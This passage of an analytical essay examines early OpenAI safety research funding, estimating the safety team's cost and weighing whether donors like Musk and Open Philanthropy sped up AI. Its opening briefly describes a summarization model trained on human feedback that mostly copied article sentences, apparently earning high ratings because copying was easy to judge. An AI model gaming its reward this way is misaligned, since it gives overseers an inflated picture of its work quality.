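About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make the model write in a more cheerful or descriptive style. Summarizing articles was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the workers liked the model's summaries very much, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the article. Copied sentences are usually accurate and easy to check, so the workers may have been rewarding what was easy to judge.

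An accident during the research showed how much a model's behavior depends on its reward. A programming error reversed the signs of both the predicted score and the penalty, so the training rewarded the text the workers would like least, while the model's English stayed fluent. The workers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only when the training had finished.

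By September 2019 this work could easily have appealed to customers, since companies would pay for accurate summaries or for text in a certain style. OpenAI now had a for-profit arm and a promise of investment from Microsoft, and it would launch its first commercial product nine months later. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and TIME names Christiano as one of its principal architects.

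The product-demand explanation is therefore plausible for this paper, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI already had people who knew how to do the work. Christiano, Amodei and Brown had developed the method two years earlier, when donations funded OpenAI. Expected products may have helped them get computing power and colleagues to apply it to language.

### What the team cost

Multiplying the number of safety researchers by OpenAI's average spending per employee gives a rough estimate of the team's cost. In 2017 OpenAI spent $28.7 million and, according to The Verge, listed 99 employees on its tax return, or about $290,000 per employee. At that rate, a team of ten would have cost about $2.9 million, a tenth of all spending.

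OpenAI had far fewer than ten safety researchers, however, and $290,000 is too low for average spending per person. It is based on 99 employees, which includes everyone OpenAI paid at any time during the year, such as interns and people who left. If we use the 55 people Amodei counted in July, OpenAI spent an average of about $522,000 per person, including an equal share of computing, rent and other costs.

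Published salaries provide a check, because US nonprofits must list their five best-paid employees other than directors, officers and certain senior managers. In 2017 the lowest-paid of OpenAI's five was Andrej Karpathy, at $424,231. Neither Amodei nor Christiano is on the list, so each presumably earned less. OpenAI also spent about $14.0 million on things other than pay, or $255,000 for each of 55 people. A safety researcher therefore cost at most about $679,000, if the safety team used no more than its share of computing.

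- Low estimate for 2017: 2 × $290,000 ≈ $0.6 million
- Middle estimate: 3 × $522,000 ≈ $1.6 million
- High estimate: 4 × $679,000 ≈ $2.7 million

The middle estimate is 5.5% of OpenAI's spending that year, with a range of 2% to about 9%. The true cost was probably below that, because the third researcher worked for at most five months of 2017 and Amodei spent some of his time on policy and on research that was not strictly about safety. The team may also have needed less than an equal share of the computing, since it trained its agents on Atari games and simple simulated robots.

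The cost for 2016 was much smaller. Amodei worked at OpenAI for about five months that year and isn't among the five employees listed, the lowest-paid of whom received $172,917. Doubling that sum to allow for computing and Christiano's internship gives about $0.3 million. Using five months of average spending per employee instead gives $0.1 million.

The size of the team in 2018 is uncertain. If safety researchers made up the same share of staff as in July 2017, there would have been five or six when OpenAI reached about 100 people, and ten would be a generous guess. Amodei's salary that year was $384,167. Five people at that salary would have cost $1.9 million, excluding computing. Ten people at that salary, plus a tenth of OpenAI's non-pay costs, would have cost $7.7 million. The higher figure is probably much too high, because most of the non-pay costs were for cloud computing and the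 debate experiment used only small pictures of digits.

| Year | Safety researchers | Estimated cost | OpenAI's spending | Musk's payments | Open Philanthropy's grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1, perhaps with an intern | $0.1m to $0.3m | $11.2m | $15.4m | none |
| 2017 | 2 to 4 | $0.6m to $2.7m | $28.7m | $12.1m | $10m |
| 2018 | perhaps 5 to 10 | $1.9m to $7.7m | $51.5m | about $3.5m | $10m |

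The same calculation is difficult for 2019 because the nonprofit and the new for-profit arm shared staff. Salaries did not fall, though. The two organizations together paid Olah about $431,000 that year, including benefits.

Either of the two largest safety-motivated donors could have paid for OpenAI's whole safety team in 2017. Open Philanthropy's $10 million was at least 3.7 times the team's cost, and Musk's $12.1 million was at least 4.5 times. At $522,000 per researcher, $10 million would have paid for 19 safety researchers, equal to more than a third of OpenAI's staff at the time. In 2018, Open Philanthropy's payment still exceeded the highest estimate of the team's cost, but Musk's payments for rent might not have covered even a team of ten, excluding computing costs.

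### Covering the cost and causing the team

These comparisons show that the donors gave enough to pay for the safety team, but not that OpenAI would have had no team if they had given less. OpenAI ended 2017 with $7.1 million in net assets. If Open Philanthropy had not made its grant, the first $10 million would have been missing, and unless someone else had replaced it, OpenAI would have been about $2.9 million short. It could have closed that gap by cutting its spending by a tenth. If it had cut every department equally, a team of three would have lost less than a third of one person's time.

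OpenAI's leaders had several reasons not to cut the safety team first, even though some researchers there doubted that useful safety work was possible yet. The leaders had written about safety from the beginning, and Amodei said most people at OpenAI thought the problem was worth considering. The team was also cheap. According to The Verge, Musk and Altman had planned in February 2016 for a budget of $35 million a year, with $20 million from Musk, $10 million from Altman and $5 million from others. The middle estimate of the safety team's cost in 2017 is less than 5% of that.

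The founders had also thought a little about future customers before Amodei arrived. In May 2016 Brockman told Musk that "we may even generate revenue ourselves one day". But the remark is too vague to explain why they hired a safety researcher two months later, and Brockman was discussing whether companies should be free to keep AI software private, not what customers might need.

Amodei told Wiblin that he joined OpenAI because it had many talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside ongoing AI research. He did not mention a donor or a safety budget, and he had already been working on safety at Google. Christiano's interest in safety was just as independent of OpenAI's donors. He had written about alignment on his own blog, and he said in his *AMA* that he left OpenAI mainly to do more theoretical work on the same problem.

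If the donors had never supported OpenAI, both men would probably have kept studying AI safety somewhere else. Amodei might have stayed at Google Brain, where Olah was still working in 2017, and Christiano might have remained at a university or found a charity to fund him. The work on human preferences would have been harder at a charity because it needed engineers and a lot of computing power, but DeepMind had both and employed half of the paper's authors.

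Musk's money may still have helped indirectly to bring Amodei, who built the safety team, to OpenAI. The talented colleagues who helped attract him were expensive. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever $1.9 million in 2016 and Ian Goodfellow, who studied adversarial examples, about $808,000. Together they received roughly a quarter of OpenAI's spending that year. Musk, its largest donor, had asked for the best researchers so that OpenAI could compete with Google.

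## Whether safety-motivated money mainly sped up AI

Musk's money helped OpenAI hire the expensive researchers who attracted Amodei, but OpenAI hired most of them to make AI more capable. Critics think safety-motivated funding at both DeepMind and OpenAI mainly sped up the development of advanced AI.

### The charge and the people who make it

The argument has four steps:

- The funders let the laboratories spend the money on almost anything.
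- The laboratories spent most of it on advancing AI.
- The funders' names helped the laboratories recruit staff and win the trust of people who worried about AI risk.
- AI therefore advanced faster than it would have otherwise, and all the funders got in return was a small safety team.

Hoffman made an early version of this argument in April 2017. He thought that while DeepMind had a comfortable lead, it could have stopped to check its work before doing anything dangerous. OpenAI's arrival made that harder, because each laboratory might skip precautions for fear that the other would finish first. OpenAI also helped other competitors catch up by publishing its results.

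In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Remmelt (2023) put this question to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Remmelt lists Tallinn's and Musk's investments in DeepMind, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and several later investments in Anthropic, and asks what would have happened without them. The post also lists non-financial help, such as the Singularity Summit that led DeepMind to Thiel.

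Fowler attacked the grant more harshly in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, arguing that anyone could have predicted that OpenAI would put profit before safety, and that the people who recommended the grant should have no further part in decisions about AI safety. By 2025 critics had extended the charge to safety researchers, particularly Amodei and others who left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

### What the money paid for

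The critics are right that the money was unrestricted. Musk and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI general support, and a company can spend the money it raises by selling shares on any part of its business.

They are also right about how OpenAI spent the money. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art, so it knew what it was supporting. Even on the highest estimate, the safety team accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending that year. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* reports that in February 2018 OpenAI agreed to spend at least $63 million on Google's cloud computing over two years, more than twice Open Philanthropy's whole grant.

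Some safety researchers also sped up AI, contrary to what dividing the budget in this way assumes. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that his team wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on". OpenAI's first GPT model was too limited for this, so he and other safety researchers worked with Alec Radford to train larger ones, which led to GPT-2. In Hao's account, Amodei then argued for making GPT-3 as big as possible, using all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer. Some colleagues would have preferred to go more gradually. Irving took the case for larger language models to DeepMind, where he circulated a memo on their benefits soon after he arrived in October 2019.

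Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should build such models quickly but delay releasing them, so that it would have time to make them safe before less careful competitors caught up. The plan was weak because he didn't control the releases. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and its publications showed other laboratories what to copy.

Christiano has given another reason why speeding up AI might not be so harmful. If AI research had gone more slowly while computer chips kept improving, a later developer could have made a sudden jump by using far more chips at once. He thinks avoiding such a jump was probably worth more than the safety research people could have done in the extra time. Critics answer that buying more chips encourages manufacturers to make more, so the jump may still be possible later. Neither side has shown how large these effects are.

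### Reputation and recruits

Musk's name clearly helped OpenAI, and even Altman has credited him with making it possible. The evidence that Open Philanthropy's name helped is weaker. Fowler said that, judging by conferences and job boards, its relationship with OpenAI had led people to work there. In the discussion Remmelt started, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that people motivated by effective altruism or concern for the long-term future had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years through their work at OpenAI. He thought Open Philanthropy's $30 million had a tiny effect in comparison.

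Greenblatt nevertheless called the grant quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had made. He thought the board seat had made OpenAI pay more attention to alignment, and that having these people at OpenAI was probably good overall. He said the grant was not the reason most of them worked there. Amodei and Christiano, the most important cases, were both at OpenAI before Open Philanthropy announced the grant, which supports his claim.

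Another participant, Nick Laing, objected that the grant could have done more harm than good even if it sped up the race by only 0.001%. Greenblatt replied that a 0.001% speed-up would be a very good trade if OpenAI became 5% more focused on alignment, though he thought the real speed-up was probably much larger. Laing then guessed that the harm from a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the benefit of the extra focus, but said he was very unsure.

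If advanced AI was otherwise 20 years away, speeding it up by 0.001% would bring it less than two hours closer, and 0.1% would bring it about a week closer. A week seems acceptable if it results in a laboratory that takes safety noticeably more seriously, but nobody has measured either the speedup or the change in focus.

### Whether OpenAI would have existed anyway

People on Open Philanthropy's side say OpenAI was virtually certain to have started without the grant. That must be right, because OpenAI was already fifteen months old at the time of the grant. But the critics' argument requires only that, without the grant, OpenAI would have had less money or would have had to accept worse terms from someone else.

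The table shows how much of OpenAI's spending the remaining contributions would have covered if one or both of its largest safety-motivated donors had given nothing and nobody had replaced them.

| Period | Spending | Without Open Philanthropy | Without Musk | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.2m | $13.8m (123%) | $3.8m (34%) | $3.8m (34%) |
| 2016 and 2017 | $39.9m | $37.0m (93%) | $19.5m (49%) | $9.5m (24%) |
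| 2016 to 2018 | $91.5m | $76.9m (84%) | $65.9m (72%) | $45.9m (50%) |

These figures are approximate, because OpenAI may not have recorded all of Musk's rent payments as contributions.

#### 2016

Musk would have been very hard to replace in OpenAI's first year. TechCrunch traced $10 million from his foundation through YC.org to OpenAI. Altman lent OpenAI $3.75 million and then forgave the loan, a gift of about $3.8 million with interest. Together, these two sums made up nearly all the contributions OpenAI recorded in 2016. The other backers had joined a $1 billion commitment, but one of them, YC Research, never gave anything, and TechCrunch found no record of a gift from Thiel.

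Without Musk's money, Altman could have asked richer friends for help, and a smaller OpenAI might have survived on less. But it probably could not have paid so many leading researchers, because about four-fifths of the money from other donors arrived after 2017.

#### 2017

OpenAI could have made modest cuts to cover the loss of Open Philanthropy's first $10 million, but losing Musk's money as well would have left it with a quarter of what it spent in its first two years.

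Investors were a possible substitute by then, because the founders were already discussing a for-profit company. In notes from November 2017 that OpenAI published, Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but thought he could also be happy with a nonprofit. If money had been short, the founders might have chosen between the two sooner, as people on the funder's side believe.

#### 2018

By 2018 OpenAI could raise money from investors. TechCrunch reports that Reid Hoffman's foundation invested $50 million in its for-profit venture that year, two and a half times what Open Philanthropy had paid by then. One investor could therefore have replaced the whole grant, though Hoffman might not have wanted to invest if OpenAI had achieved less without it.

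Some critics think this last point is decisive. They compare AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors. On those invented numbers, a laboratory with $100 million has a 63% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With another $30 million, the chance rises to 73%. The grant would then have had a real effect even though OpenAI had other donors.

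The funder's side replies that investors do not wait for one great success. Vicarious, another AI laboratory, raised money several times because people liked its story and saw smaller results along the way. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI partly supports both views. Bill Gates doubted the deal until April 2019, when researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, and Hao writes that this persuaded him just enough for it to go ahead. But other Microsoft executives had already decided to invest.

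Open Philanthropy's grant probably had a small effect on OpenAI's progress, and it is unclear whether it sped that progress up or slowed it down. The grant may have funded research that attracted Microsoft, or it may have delayed OpenAI's search for investors who could spend much more. Musk's money almost certainly sped OpenAI up, because nobody else was funding it on that scale in 2016.

Speeding up OpenAI would not necessarily speed up AI as a whole. Several readers told Hoffman that Google Brain, Facebook and others already had large research groups. One of them, Andrew Schreiber, thought DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo had done far more to start a race, because its victories over the best players had alarmed governments and scientists in Asia. That view was reasonable in 2017, but later events favor Hoffman, at least on language models. Google and DeepMind were slow to invest heavily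 in them until OpenAI had shown what they could do.

### DeepMind without its worried investors

The charge is much weaker for DeepMind. If Musk and Tallinn had not invested their roughly £4 million and nobody else had bought their shares, the company would still have had about £28 million in cash when Google bought it, enough to last almost nine months at its 2014 rate of spending. DeepMind therefore did not depend on their money to survive. Founders Fund probably was essential in the first year, but it doesn't count as a safety-motivated funder.

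Tallinn, who held about 1% of DeepMind, fits the first half of the charge, since he put no restriction on how the company used his money and most of it must have paid for advancing AI. But there is no sign that his name attracted staff, and his investment was too small to change DeepMind's progress much. Yudkowsky's introduction of the founders to Thiel, which cost almost nothing, probably sped DeepMind up more than Tallinn's money did.

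### The funders' later judgements

Karnofsky has partly agreed with the critics. He told Patel that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, which is bad all else being equal, but that this was not the only consideration. He thought a philanthropist should seriously study the possible harms beforehand and accept that some grants will have unintended effects.

Defenders of the grant replied to Fowler that its aim was the partnership, not speeding up OpenAI. Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also expected the general support to do some good, which suggests it was at least comfortable with helping OpenAI grow.

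Fowler answered that the influence had been disappointing anyway, since OpenAI's board had failed to remove Altman. The board dismissed him in November 2023, two years after Karnofsky had left it, but he soon returned. A defender replied that for a time it had looked plausible that Altman would stay away, and nobody would have called the influence underwhelming if he had. That's fair, but it concerns what later directors did and hardly shows what Karnofsky achieved before 2020.

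In March 2023, Moskovitz, whose money paid for the grant, wrote, "My hope is we actually slowed acceleration by participating," and added that he was "quite skeptical of the view that we added to it." This reads more like a defense of the grant, though TechCrunch presents it as a sign that he had soured on OpenAI. No published evidence shows that the slowing he hoped for happened.

Tallinn has been more critical of his own approach. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor in April 2023. Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded had just declined to sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. He complained that people who were worried in private avoided acting in public. He had also had mixed feelings about funding Anthropic. He was glad to see a company focused on safety, but thought, "this is proliferation," because another competitor could speed up development.

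These remarks support the charge only in part. Tallinn admitted that his investments had not given him the influence he wanted and that one of them might have made the race worse, but he did not say that his DeepMind shares had sped up AI. An early investor in Anthropic has more recently defended investments like Tallinn's by arguing that well-known founders can easily raise money elsewhere, while a worried investor can spend the profits on AI safety.

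Musk regrets his donations for a different reason. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he told the court in April 2026 he had been "a fool" to put money into OpenAI. In his lawsuit, he complains that OpenAI turned a charity into a business. He had wanted OpenAI to keep up with Google, so he had little ground to object that his gifts helped it advance. In March 2023 he founded xAI, which gave OpenAI and Google another competitor.

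Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, so he has a stake in the question. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, he lists 39 projects he would like people to take on. He says safety work used to be mostly theory and persuasion but now offers plenty of concrete tasks. More capable systems are probably part of the reason, since they give researchers more to test, but they also make the work more urgent.

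### Paying for both

Money can pay for both a safety team and faster AI, so the charge that it mainly sped up AI doesn't refute the funder explanation. In Musk's case the two claims support each other, because if OpenAI would have been much smaller without him, his donations helped create both its first safety jobs and the much larger effort around them. The middle estimate for 2017 is that OpenAI spent about $17 on other things for every dollar on the safety team.

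If others would have replaced Open Philanthropy's $30 million, the grant did little to speed up AI, but it also did little for safety research, because OpenAI would have employed the same safety researchers anyway. The grant's defenders can still credit it with anything Karnofsky changed as a director, because a different funder might not have asked for a board seat or used it to argue for safety research.
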